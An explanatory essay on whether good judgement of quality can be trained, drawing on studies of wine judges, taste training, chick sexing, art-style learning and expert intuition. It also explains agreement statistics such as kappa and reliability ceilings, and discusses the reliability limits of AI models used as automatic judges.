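# Is good judgement of quality a trainable skill? Evidence from expert connoisseurs, trained raters and evaluators of AI

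## What would show that judging quality is a skill?

Judging quality means telling better work from worse. Wine judges, art experts, editors, examiners and peer reviewers do it for a living, and in the past few years people and AI models have begun to grade AI output on a large scale. Some judges are called connoisseurs, meaning that others credit them with fine judgement of a kind of object through long acquaintance with it. Most of these fields run courses and apprenticeships on the assumption that the ability comes with practice and teaching. That assumption is hard to check when there is no answer key, meaning an independent fact or outcome to compare a judgement with. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but an editor who turns down a novel may never learn whether it was bad.

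Suppose a judge at a wine competition has thirty glasses to score. Three of them, placed well apart, hold wine from the same bottle, but nobody has told her. She scores these three 90, 84 and 88 out of 100. Hodgson (2008) gave real judges this test in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*.

The spread of the three scores shows only her self-consistency, which is how closely a judge repeats a verdict on the same item. Many sources call this reliability. A judge who gave every wine 88 would pass the test perfectly but be useless, because she would show no discrimination, the ability to notice differences between items and respond to them. A judge can also discriminate well but be inconsistent. She might pick out the odd glass every time when the wines stand side by side, yet give scores that rise through the afternoon.

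Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argued that an expert needs both discrimination and consistency, and proposed measuring expertise as a ratio that rises with discrimination and falls with inconsistency. The ratio has the advantage of not needing an answer key. For the same reason, a judge who consistently gave higher marks to darker wines would score well, even if colour had nothing to do with quality.

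Agreement is how closely different judges' verdicts on the same items match. Two judges who learned from the same teacher may agree closely because they share the teacher's prejudices. Accuracy is how well judgements match a fact or outcome established independently of the judges. A taster's identification of the grape can be checked in this way, but it is less clear what would settle whether the wine deserves a gold medal. The philosopher David Hume's question of what makes one critic better than another starts from that difficulty. Accuracy does not require agreement, since a referee who alone spots the error in a proof is right even though the other referees disagree. Reasoning consistently does not guarantee accuracy either. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) gives the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars but whose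 predictions bear no relation to what happens.

Automatic judges, which are AI models that score or compare outputs, can also be self-consistent without discriminating quality. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 of them compare pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Two repeated their verdicts almost perfectly (test-retest above 0.95) but strongly favoured answers in one position. A model that always chose the first answer would be perfectly self-consistent without discriminating quality at all. A self-consistent judge can also disagree with other judges. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), one automatic judge gave identical scores on three runs for 94% of items, but its ranking of the items correlated with a second model's at only 0.60. Automatic judges are not always self-consistent, either. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most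 consistent model tested on a set of conversational answers gave the same verdict on all three runs in 61.3% of cases.

The word "calibration" has two uses in this literature. Calibration of confidence is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. It is often poor, and Larrick and Feiler report that people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. Good calibration doesn't require accuracy, because someone who says "fifty-fifty" before every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but can't predict the result. Calibration to a standard means adjusting raters, human or automatic, until they score as a reference group does, which makes them accurate only if the group is right.

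### Measuring agreement and consistency

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Judges are often asked which of two works is better. Two people who answered by tossing coins would agree on half of such pairs on average, so 75% agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

A result near chance can reflect the choice of pairs as well as the judges. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a study of taste in AI agents that work on long tasks, four models tried to pick the better of two candidates in engineering problems, seeing only the candidates. On all the proposed questions, each model picked the candidate labelled as better between 76% and 86% of the time. After the researchers filtered out trivial questions, any two of the same models agreed with each other on average 51.7% of the time on the harder questions that remained.

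With verdicts such as "medal" and "no medal", chance agreement may be far above 50%, because judges who both hand out medals freely will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the judges agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and below 0 when they agree less often than that. The counts below come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), but the wine judges are made up for illustration.

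| | Judge B: medal | Judge B: no medal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: medal** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| **Judge A: no medal** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The judges agree on 80 + 5 = 85 wines out of 100. Judge A gives medals to 90% of the wines and Judge B to 85%. If each awarded medals at random at those rates, both would give a medal to 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the wines and both would deny one to 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 78%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. If each judge had given medals to roughly half the wines, chance agreement would have been 50% and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Shankar and Bangdiwala get a kappa of −0.05 from 90% agreement in a more lopsided table.

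This happens with real data too. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial had assigned treatments to individuals or to communities, but kappa was 0.04. They agreed 87% of the time on whether the trials were of good or poor quality, and kappa was 0.74. Both Zec and colleagues and Shankar and Bangdiwala conclude that researchers should use other coefficients, which stay closer to the raw figure when one category dominates. But the sample may be to blame. Each evaluator put at least 51 of the 57 trials in the "individual" category, which left few cases to test whether they could tell the two categories apart, and the confidence interval around 0.04 ran from −1 to 1. A kappa that uncertain is closer to no result than to evidence of poor agreement.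 Anyone testing judges needs a set of items with enough good and bad work in it.

It also follows that kappas from different studies can be compared only if the categories were about equally common in each. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, adds this warning to the usual rule of thumb that values above 0.60 are "substantial". In the study by Norman and colleagues, the best automatic judge on one test matched human verdicts 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues present the gap as a measure of how much raw agreement overstates a judge's performance. Some of the gap may come from how verdicts were counted rather than from chance, because the 85% leaves out pairs that people had called a tie.

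Scores on a scale are commonly compared using the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. The correlation between one judge's scores for the same items on two occasions measures self-consistency. Between two judges, it measures agreement only loosely, because it doesn't reflect differences in severity. In an example from Stemler, one judge gives a 3 to a group of essays that another judge gives a 1. If the two-point gap holds for every essay, the correlation between their scores is perfect even though they never give the same mark.

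The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between items and not from judges or chance. In its simplest form it is

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + all other variance)

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between essays. If those differences contribute a variance of 4 and everything else, including the judges' severity, contributes 12, the correlation is 4/16, or 0.25. *SCRIBE* (2026) explains that this is also the expected correlation between two single raters' scores, and distinguishes it from the reliability of an average, which is much higher. If one rating has reliability r, the mean of n ratings has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), because different raters' errors partly cancel out. In *SCRIBE*, averages of eight ratings had reliabilities between 0.72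 and 0.84. By the same formula, a single rating there would have a reliability of only about 0.24 to 0.40. A panel's average can therefore be reliable even when its members' individual ratings are not, so high panel reliability is poor evidence of individual skill.

### How self-consistency limits accuracy

A test in which a judge unknowingly scores the same items twice can show the upper limit of her accuracy without an answer key. If her two sets of scores correlate at r, her scores cannot correlate with the true scores above the square root of r.

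The reasoning takes a few steps. Split each score into a stable part, which is what the judge would give the wine on average over a great many tastings, and an error that differs from one tasting to the next. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the wines, only the stable part can make her first and second scores rise and fall together. The correlation r between them is then the share of the variance in her scores that the stable part supplies. Her errors cannot help her to track the truth, so the correlation of her scores with the truth works out as

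accuracy = √r × (correlation of the stable part with the truth)

The last term cannot exceed 1, so accuracy cannot exceed √r. If a judge's repeat scores correlate at 0.50, her accuracy can be at most about 0.71, and if they correlate at 0.25, it can be at most 0.50. Her scores can correlate better with the truth than with her own repeat scores because comparing two of her scores includes her error twice, while comparing one score with the truth includes it only once.

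Klein, Stoppenbrink and colleagues (2023), in *The relative area score for sublingual varices reliability measurement*, applied the rule to the findings of 23 clinicians who looked for swollen veins in photographs of the underside of the tongue. They split the clinicians into two groups, whose average findings correlated at 0.847. No other medical measurement, however good, could therefore correlate with such findings above 0.920. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derived the same limit for a perfect predictor of average ratings, allowing for some items being noisier than others, and tested it on four collections of ratings of speech, films and music. He used one half of the raters to estimate how well their averages should correlate with those of the other half. For films, the estimate was 0.734 and the actual correlation was 0.728. The fit was similarly close in two of the other collections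 but looser in the fourth, where the estimate was 0.258 and the actual correlation was 0.297.

The ceiling drops further when the standard of truth is itself noisy. The general formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman and appears in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a judge's self-consistency is 0.50 and the outcome's reliability is 0.80, the observed correlation can be at most about 0.63.

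Often the only available standard is the average opinion of other people, and its reliability depends heavily on how many people are asked. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked, and a single rating per image had a reliability of only 0.138. The highest correlation any predictor could reach was 0.366 against one rating per image, 0.780 against the mean of ten and 0.870 against the mean of twenty. A judge who seems to disagree with "the public" may therefore be disagreeing with a few noisy ratings. The paper notes that this ceiling applies to agreement with the people who supplied the ratings, not with an idealised universal observer.

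A judge's actual accuracy can be well below this limit. The astrologer's repeat verdicts might correlate at 1, which would allow perfect accuracy, but his accuracy would still be zero. The measured r will be too high if the judge recognises the repeated wine or remembers her earlier score, and too low for general use if all the wines in the test are much alike. The limit also applies to single scores. If a judge with a reliability of 0.50 tastes everything twice and averages her scores, her reliability rises to 0.67 and her limit to 0.82.

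Training can make a judge more accurate just by making her more consistent. Suppose that the stable part of a wine judge's opinion correlates with the truth at 0.60, and that a course raises her self-consistency from 0.50 to 0.80 without changing that opinion. Her accuracy rises from 0.42 to 0.54, even though she has learned nothing new about wine.

### What a test of training needs

A course for wine judges could help them notice finer differences, such as a faint taint they used to miss. It could also help them apply a shared standard more consistently, so that a silver medal from one judge means the same as a silver from another. And it could make them right more often about something that others can check independently, like the grape or the vintage. Each gain needs its own test. Researchers can test whether judges notice finer differences by asking them to pick the odd glass out of three.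 Hidden repeats, kappa and the intraclass correlation give evidence of how consistently judges use a standard, and only an answer key can establish that they are right more often. A course may deliver one of these gains without the others, so a rise in agreement doesn't prove that judges notice finer differences.

Evidence of any gain has to include a comparison, either of the same people before and after training or of trained people with an untrained group. The best studies do both. People tend to do better on a second test because they know the format. If the organisers choose the worst scorers for training, some of them will have scored badly by chance and will improve without any help. An untrained group that sits both tests shows how large these effects are. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, because volunteers for a wine course probably already differ from other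 people.

The final test must use items the student has never seen. A student who has learned that a certain painting is a forgery can get that painting right from memory, without being able to judge others. The new pictures should preferably be by other artists or from another collection, because the training examples may share some accidental clue.

Testing students on new items does not rule out imitation. Suppose a trainer overrates strongly oaky wines and corrects his students whenever their scores differ from his. Good students will learn to overrate oak too, even in wines that neither he nor they have tasted before. They will agree more with him and with each other, and their self-consistency will probably rise as well. Stemler relays a related warning that training raters to a forced consensus makes their scores less independent, which may threaten the validity of the result. Agreement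 between raters provides less information when they have been trained to give the same mark than when they reach it separately.

The surest check is an answer key made independently of the trainer. Without one, a study can compare the students with experts who had no part in the course, or test whether the students repeat the trainer's known errors. These checks are weaker because the other experts may have the same bias, but in some fields they may be the best available. Teaching people to imitate can still be useful. An examination board, for example, has good reason to want every marker to apply its scheme in the same way. But that consistency doesn't prove that the markers now notice more in an essay than they did before.

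Much of the popular evidence for trained judgement compares experts with novices. This comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of selection. Suppose a thousand people with palates of varying quality take up wine tasting, and practice does nothing for them. Those who do badly get discouraged and leave. After ten years fifty remain, mostly people who had good palates at the start, and they easily beat a group of beginners. An observer would naturally credit their ten years of experience.

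Larrick and Feiler raise this point about the well-known figure of ten years or 10,000 hours of practice. Researchers arrived at it by finding experts and counting back. People with natural ability are often the only ones who feel encouraged to continue, so the figure may describe how long a gifted person needs to become a master, without showing what the same hours would do for the median person. The hours vary widely even among the successful, and some chess players have become grandmasters after about 3,000. Selection and training can both contribute to a gap between experts and novices, so practice may still help, but the gap measures only their combined effect.

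Separating the effect of training from that of selection requires either measuring people before they start and following all of them, including those who give up, or assigning training at random. Few people would let chance decide how they spend ten years, so randomised experiments mostly cover hours or weeks, and their findings about short courses may not hold for a career. Comparing experts with novices is more informative when it shows no gap. Early studies that Larrick and Feiler review found practising clinical psychologists no better at diagnosis than psychology students. In that task, at least, neither the selection of practitioners nor their years of work had produced a measurable advantage.

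## What changes in a person who learns to tell fine differences?

Experiments on the senses offer the best evidence that people can learn to notice more, because the experimenter knows what is in the glass or who painted the picture. Psychologists call this perceptual learning, which Goldstone's *Perceptual Learning* (1998) defines as a relatively long-lasting change in the perceptual system that comes from experience and improves a creature's ability to respond to its environment. In 1890 the psychologist William James gave the example of a person who could taste whether a glass of wine came from the upper or the lower half of the bottle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) counts this as perceptual learning only if the change lasts and the drinker tastes the difference, rather than working it out from sediment in the glass.

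There are several ways to measure such a change, and a person can improve on one without improving on the others. A detection threshold is the weakest solution a person can tell from plain water, and a recognition threshold is the weakest whose taste she can also name. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest gap between two stimuli that she can detect. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, propose using these gaps to map all the smells a person can tell apart. On their account, perceptual learning divides the map more finely.

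### Four processes

Differentiation, one of the four processes into which Goldstone sorts perceptual learning, is how people come to distinguish things that used to seem the same. Eleanor and James Gibson based their 1955 account of perceptual learning on this idea, arguing that learners start using information that was always available. In their research, people who practised identifying scribbles got better at telling them apart without being told whether they were right. Goldstone adds that people typically learn such distinctions faster if they attach a different name or response to each object.

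In unitization, a person who used to check several parts separately comes to detect them as one unit. A fluent reader, for example, takes in a common word at a glance instead of spelling it out as a child does. In *Perceptual Learning*, Goldstone and Byrge (2015) describe the result as a single functional unit that becomes active when a familiar complex arrangement appears. A taster who recognises a grape variety straight away, without going through its aromas one by one, may be doing something similar.

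Attentional weighting means giving more attention to the features that matter for a task and less to the rest. In one of Goldstone's own experiments, people learned to sort squares into two groups by one feature while a second, irrelevant feature also varied. Afterwards they were better at telling apart squares that differed in the relevant feature, especially near the boundary between the groups. The process can also make people respond less to some differences. Babies respond to differences between speech sounds at two months, but by ten months they stop responding to those their language doesn't use. Goldstone cautions that the older babies may still hear these differences but treat them as unimportant.

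In the fourth process, stimulus imprinting, a person develops specialised detectors for things they meet often. For example, people make out spoken words more accurately in a familiar voice. But imprinting can preserve irrelevant details along with useful ones. Doctors find a skin disorder easier to diagnose when it resembles a case they have seen before, even if the resemblance is in features irrelevant to the diagnosis.

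These categories are not settled. Goldstone and Byrge describe only three mechanisms, leaving out imprinting, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports doubts that any one model can cover all forms of perceptual learning.

At least some of the changes happen early in perception. Goldstone reports that practice at telling small movements apart changes the brain's electrical response in the first tenth of a second after a stimulus. Monkeys that learn to distinguish tones of slightly different pitch develop larger areas of cortex for those tones. With training, people can detect an offset between two lines that is smaller than the spacing between light receptors in the eye.

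However, these gains are often narrow. People who practise with horizontal lines frequently get no better with vertical ones, or with lines that fall on another part of the retina. Varied examples make training slower but help people with new cases. Japanese speakers who were taught with natural words, many different speakers and immediate feedback learned to distinguish the English sounds "r" and "l", and could still do so with new words and voices. So a wine student who trains on a single producer's bottles might learn something that doesn't help with any other producer's.

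### Three days of tasting sugar

Researchers at Tohoku University in Japan tried to sharpen people's sense of sweetness in three days. They first measured the thresholds of 40 healthy adults for glucose, fructose, sucrose, maltose and lactose, according to Tohoku University's *How a Gourmet's Palate Becomes Refined*. The training group then tasted the five sugars at concentrations close to their own thresholds and tried to recall which was which. They continued until they could identify the sugars both above and below those thresholds, according to Nautilus' *How to Taste More Intensely* (2025). Their thresholds fell for all five sugars. Asian Scientist's *Rewiring Sweetness* (2026) reports that the fall was marked compared with an untrained control group.

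All five sugars act on the same family of receptors on the tongue, so Asian Scientist attributes the gain to changes in the brain. That inference is reasonable, but lower thresholds are only indirect evidence for it. A lower threshold means that a person can taste a weaker solution. She might do that without being able to tell glucose from fructose in an ordinary sweet drink, so the result doesn't necessarily show better discrimination within a single taste, as Tohoku University presents it. The participants did learn to name the sugars, but in samples they had practised on.

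Otsubo, Miyagi and colleagues (2022) tested the same method in an earlier trial, *Improving taste sensitivity in healthy adults using taste recall training*. They randomly assigned 42 adults to a training group or a control group. To measure sensitivity, they placed small paper discs soaked in sweet, salty, sour or bitter solutions on each person's tongue, and recorded the weakest of five strengths at which the person named the taste. The training group practised matching the tastes at their threshold with the same tastes one step stronger, then moved on to weaker discs. The table shows the average thresholds on the five-step scale, where a lower number means greater sensitivity.

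| Taste | Trained: before | Trained: after | Untrained: before | Untrained: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 2.19 | 1.52 | 2.19 | 1.95 |
| Salty | 2.00 | 1.38 | 1.86 | 2.05 |
| Sour | 2.48 | 1.76 | 2.33 | 2.24 |
| Bitter | 2.24 | 1.71 | 2.05 | 1.85 |

The trained group improved by a third to four fifths of a step more than the untrained group. The steps are large, since the weakest sugar solution contains 0.3% sucrose and the next weakest 2.5%. Otsubo and colleagues found significant changes in the trained group and none in the untrained group, but they analysed each group separately, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between the groups. They also measured the trained group's thresholds before every session, so some of the gain may come from practice at the test. They did not check how long the gain lasted.

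People can improve a lot at a test just by taking it. Höhl and Busch-Stockfisch (2015), in *The influence of sensory training on taste sensitivity*, gave 41 students five 90-minute training sessions in one week and gave 35 others no training. At the start, the students needed an average of 12.9 millimoles of sucrose per litre to recognise the taste as sweet. After the course, the trained students needed 6.6 and the untrained students needed 7.2, so just taking the tests had produced about nine tenths of the improvement.

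Only the trained students became better at detecting sucrose. Their detection threshold fell from 1.73 to 1.41 millimoles per litre, and twenty-nine weeks later, with no further training, it was still 1.47. Both groups also kept their gains in recognising sweetness. The course covered sight, touch, smell and the theory of tasting as well as taste, so it may have been less effective at improving sensitivity to sugar than three days spent on faint sugar solutions.

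### Learning what to look for

Hatcheries that produce laying hens want to remove male chicks as soon as possible after hatching. Professional chick sexers look at a pinhead-sized bump inside each chick's vent for less than a second, and sort about 1,000 birds an hour with more than 98% accuracy. Their decisions can be checked against the bird's internal organs. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts say they often have no idea how they decide, which makes the skill sound impossible to explain to a beginner.

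Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, explained much of the skill of sexing chicks on one page. They interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and had him circle the important region in each of 18 photographs. They saw that the bump in this region was rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. They showed the photographs to 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a page that explained where to look and what shape to look for, and judged the photographs again in a different order. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 84%. Among people who took the test twice without reading the page, accuracy fell from 59% to 54%.

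Five professional sexers with an average of 24 years' full-time experience scored 72%. This does not mean that the novices had become better at the job, because the photographs showed mainly rare and difficult types, and some made the shape of the bump misleading. With a live chick, a sexer can also change the pressure of her fingers to see the bump more clearly. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the photographs by how common each type is, the gap narrowed, with the professionals at 84% and the instructed novices at 90%. The professionals said they had reached 95% accuracy on live birds in two or three months but needed two to six years to reach their best, partly because they had to learn some very rare types.

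The pattern of errors is better evidence that the novices had learned part of the professionals' skill. Before instruction, how hard novices found each photograph correlated only weakly with how hard professionals found it (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82. The design has weaknesses, though, because the instructed and uninstructed groups came from different universities and everyone saw the same photographs twice. Nobody received the answers, so memory alone could not have produced the gain, but new photographs would have been a stronger test.

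It is also unclear whether the novices' perception changed. Goldstone points out that they may already have been able to tell round from flat, and learned from the page only which shape meant "male". If so, they became more accurate without noticing finer differences than before. A judge who has looked at the wrong part of an object for years might improve just as quickly if told where to look.

A painter's style is harder to reduce to a rule, and students usually learn it from examples. Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, tested whether the order of the examples matters. They showed 120 students six landscapes by each of 12 painters, for three seconds each, with the painter's name underneath. For half of the painters, all six pictures came in a row. The other painters' pictures were mixed together. The students then saw new paintings by the same painters and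 chose the painter of each from a list of all 12 names. In the first round of the test, they named the right painter 61% of the time if they had seen the painter's work mixed with others', and 35% of the time if they had seen it in a block. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

Kornell and Bjork had expected the opposite result, because seeing one painter's pictures in a row should make it easier to notice what they have in common. They suggest that mixing helps because it puts different painters side by side, which draws attention to what distinguishes them. Although 78% of the students did better on the painters they had seen mixed, 78% said after the test that blocks had been at least as good. Students' sense of how much they are learning is therefore poor evidence that a course works.

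Mixing might have helped the students only to remember names. To check this, Kornell and Bjork ran a second experiment in which 80 students said whether each new painting was by any of the painters they had studied. The students correctly accepted 77% of paintings by painters from the mixed sets and 67% by painters from the blocks. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Is spacing really the “friend of induction”?*, repeated this experiment online with 123 people and got 75% and 66%. The advantage appeared in the first quarter of the test, the only part they had planned to analyse, but reversed in the second and fourth quarters. Kornell and Bjork had argued that later answers are less informative because the test paintings blur people's idea of each style.

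In the repeat experiment, people also wrongly accepted about half of the paintings by other artists, which Kornell and Bjork had chosen because they resembled the studied work. A few minutes of examples had given people only a rough idea of each style. Mixed examples do seem to help more generally. *Similarity matters* (2019) combined the results of 59 studies and found a moderate average advantage of 0.42 standard deviations.

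### What wine experts gain

Repeated exposure to a faint smell can lower an untrained person's detection threshold. *The impact of expertise in olfaction* (Royet, Plailly and colleagues, 2013) reviews several experiments that found this, including some in which people learned to detect androstenone, a compound they had been unable to smell at all. But the studies in the review that compared wine professionals with novices found no difference in their thresholds for tannin, alcohol or a chemical unconnected with wine.

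One possible explanation is that wine experts rarely practise detecting barely perceptible smells, because they spend their time describing and comparing wines whose smells are well above threshold. *Perceptual Learning in the Chemical Senses* likewise points to a mismatch between how people acquire wine expertise and the threshold tests researchers use. Royet and colleagues add that some test procedures may have been inadequate. In any case, a sommelier's skill probably does not come from an unusually sensitive nose.

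Experts are better at telling smells apart and remembering them. In one study, sommeliers were better than untrained people at discriminating between eugenol (which smells of cloves) and citral (which smells of lemon) in a mixture, although they said they met these smells only occasionally at work. If that advantage came from their training, the training had carried over to other smells. Practice seems to have limits, however. Untrained people can pick out only three or four components of a mixture, and a panel of eight professional perfumers and flavourists could not pick out more, though they made fewer mistakes than trained non-experts when the mixture had only two or three components.

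Most of this evidence compares experts with novices at a single point in time, so selection may explain part of the experts' advantage. Royet and colleagues describe no study that tested wine students at both the start and end of a course. Experiments with beginners partly fill this gap. In one, novice beer drinkers became better at telling beers apart as they gained tasting experience.

Researchers disagree about how much vocabulary contributes to expertise in tasting. Goldstone reports that in the beer study, tasting more beers improved discrimination but learning more terms for their flavours did not. But Royet and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who learned names for particular odours were much better at telling them apart a day later. They also cite a proposal that experts and novices perceive wine in much the same way and differ mainly in how they describe it. In most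 tests of discrimination and memory, people can silently name what they smell, so it is hard to know whether an expert has smelled more or only remembered it better.

How much words help may depend on the learner's stage. In a working paper described in the Harvard Gazette's *How to think like a gourmand*, Kathryn LaTour of Cornell University and John Deighton of Harvard Business School distinguished novices, enthusiasts and experts. Novices benefited from the usual analytical tools, such as flavour wheels and tasting grids. Enthusiasts who instead turned their impressions into shapes, pictures and short stories recognised coffee, chocolate, wine and beer more like experts do. They also often recalled wines better than enthusiasts who used the analytical tools. LaTour and Deighton think enthusiasts can become so attached to the standard words that they stop attending to the taste.

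These results don't necessarily conflict. A name can give a beginner something to look for and help her compare the wine in front of her with one she drank a minute ago. It may be less helpful to someone who already knows the main flavours and needs to notice something not on the list. Royet and colleagues conclude that the perceptual side of wine expertise develops quickly through mere exposure, whereas the verbal side takes many years.

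### Judging without making

None of the people in these experiments had to make what they judged. Kornell and Bjork's students learned to recognise a painter's style without painting anything, and sommeliers do not need to have made wine. *Developing taste*, an essay on how researchers learn to judge ideas, draws on a range of studies to argue that judgement can be taught directly, for instance by having students compare examples or assess each other's work. Most professors who judge research well began by doing research, but *Developing taste* points out that this does not prove their judgement came from doing it. They may have learned as much from years of reading and criticising other people's work.

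Judging and making still support each other. A writer who can't tell good paragraphs from bad ones can't know which of her own to keep, and a critic may know that a chapter is dull without knowing how to fix it. The essay quotes the novelist Neil Gaiman's advice to writers that readers are almost always right when they say something doesn't work and almost always wrong when they say exactly how to fix it.

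Spotting a flaw and repairing it are separate skills, and people can have either one without the other. The essay cites a 1994 study by Hacker and colleagues in which people could correct errors that were pointed out to them but failed to find them unaided. In a 2026 study by Dickey and colleagues, students who evaluated AI-written solutions often realised that something was wrong but could rarely work out the correct principle. A course in judging may therefore be enough for a competition judge, who only has to pick the better entry. An editor or a supervisor also has to say how to improve the work, and the essay argues that experience of making such work helps a great deal with that.

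### Noticing a difference and preferring one side of it

A person can learn to tell two things apart perfectly without learning which is better. Chick sexers know which chicks are preferred because their customers want hens, but someone who can tell Seurat from Braque, or maltose from lactose, doesn't thereby know which is better. Someone who learns to detect a faint smoky note in wine still has to decide whether it makes the wine better or worse.

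Experience can also change what people like, sometimes without their noticing. *How we learn to like* (Hong, 2025) reviews research on unfamiliar foods. In one study, people ate bread of varying saltiness for several days. On the first day they ate least of the bread they liked least, but by the fifth they ate as much of it as of the bread they had originally liked best. Part of the change may come from mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar, which researchers have also studied with paintings.

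Changes in perception are hard to separate from changes in liking. When Korean consumers first tried cheeses such as Gorgonzola and Parmigiano Reggiano, many described them as bitter or unbalanced, but fewer did after repeated tastings. The tasters might have become less sensitive to the bitterness, noticed other flavours that balanced it, or come to like the cheese and described it more kindly. Frequent coffee drinkers are less sensitive than occasional drinkers to astringent and earthy flavours, so familiarity can reduce discrimination as well as increase it.

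In another study, Indonesian consumers tried spinach dishes made with different versions of doenjang, a Korean soybean paste that was new to them. At first they liked all the versions about equally, but after four tastings they had clear favourites. Hong takes this as a sign that they had learned to tell finer differences and had formed a standard for comparison. But the standard was their own liking, and people used to eating different foods might have come to prefer a different version. Similarly, a student who finishes a wine course with a new preference for sharp, dry wines may have learned to taste more in them or may have got used to the acidity, and her preference alone wouldn't show which.

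## When does feedback make judgement better?

A trainee chick sexer can find out within minutes whether she was right about a bird, because its internal organs show its sex. A student on a wine course usually finds out only whether her teacher agrees with her. Both will probably change how they judge in response to this feedback. Whether they become more accurate depends on what the feedback contains and on whether there are consistent patterns to learn.

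### Two conditions for skilled intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is the best-known account of when experience produces skill, and was written by two psychologists who expected to disagree about it. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitive judgements went wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were often right. The paper starts from the view that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind something stored in memory. This can work only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning features with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people have an adequate opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

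Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them in detail and identified signs of infection. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers later used the signs as the basis of a course for new nurses.

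People who pick individual stocks get plenty of practice and quick results, but they lack valid cues. If public information could predict how a stock would do, the stock's price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein say long-term political forecasters lack valid cues too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. A cue can be valid without being certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but her skill at finding favourable bets still improves with practice.

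Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments with such feedback "wicked", and those where feedback is accurate and people can safely learn from it "kind". His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them, so each case made him more confident in a worthless intuition.

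Even when both conditions seem to hold, people may learn the wrong cues. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to find out which players succeeded, yet Kahneman and Klein report that the scouts paid too much attention to a player's appearance and too little to more important variables. Larrick and Feiler point out that people also need practice that challenges them if they are to keep improving. Someone who has spent 10,000 hours on elementary medical cases won't necessarily be able to diagnose a difficult one.

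When cues are valid but weak, simple formulas tend to do better than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared the two, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the human judges in 8, with no difference in the other 65. A formula can pick up a weak regularity that a person would miss, and it applies the same weights every time. Consistency alone can make a large difference. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians use personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models used only the clinicians' own weightings, so the gain must have come from applying them consistently.

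### Which tasks favour expertise

In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau looked for features that distinguish tasks experienced people do well from tasks they do badly. He found good performance among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, chess masters and astronomers, for example, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and people who select staff. The features that favoured good performance included predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback. He added that it helps if the thing being judged stays the same, like a soil sample, rather than changing, like a patient's state of mind.

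Paintings and finished novels have this last advantage, but it is much harder to say what a predictable outcome would be for them. In research, the problem is instead that it may take years to learn whether a question was a good choice.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. It makes a question such as "Is she a good judge of wine?" hard to answer, because she might be excellent at detecting faults and no better than a beginner at predicting how a young wine will age.

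### Why confidence is a poor guide

People cannot easily tell which of their intuitions come from skill. Kahneman and Klein argue that correct and mistaken intuitions feel much the same. Confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together, so several pieces of weak evidence that agree can make a person very confident.

As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. After watching and interviewing each candidate, he felt he knew how well the person would do. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity. His experience suggests that statistical feedback may do little to change how confident a judge feels, even when the judge accepts the figures.

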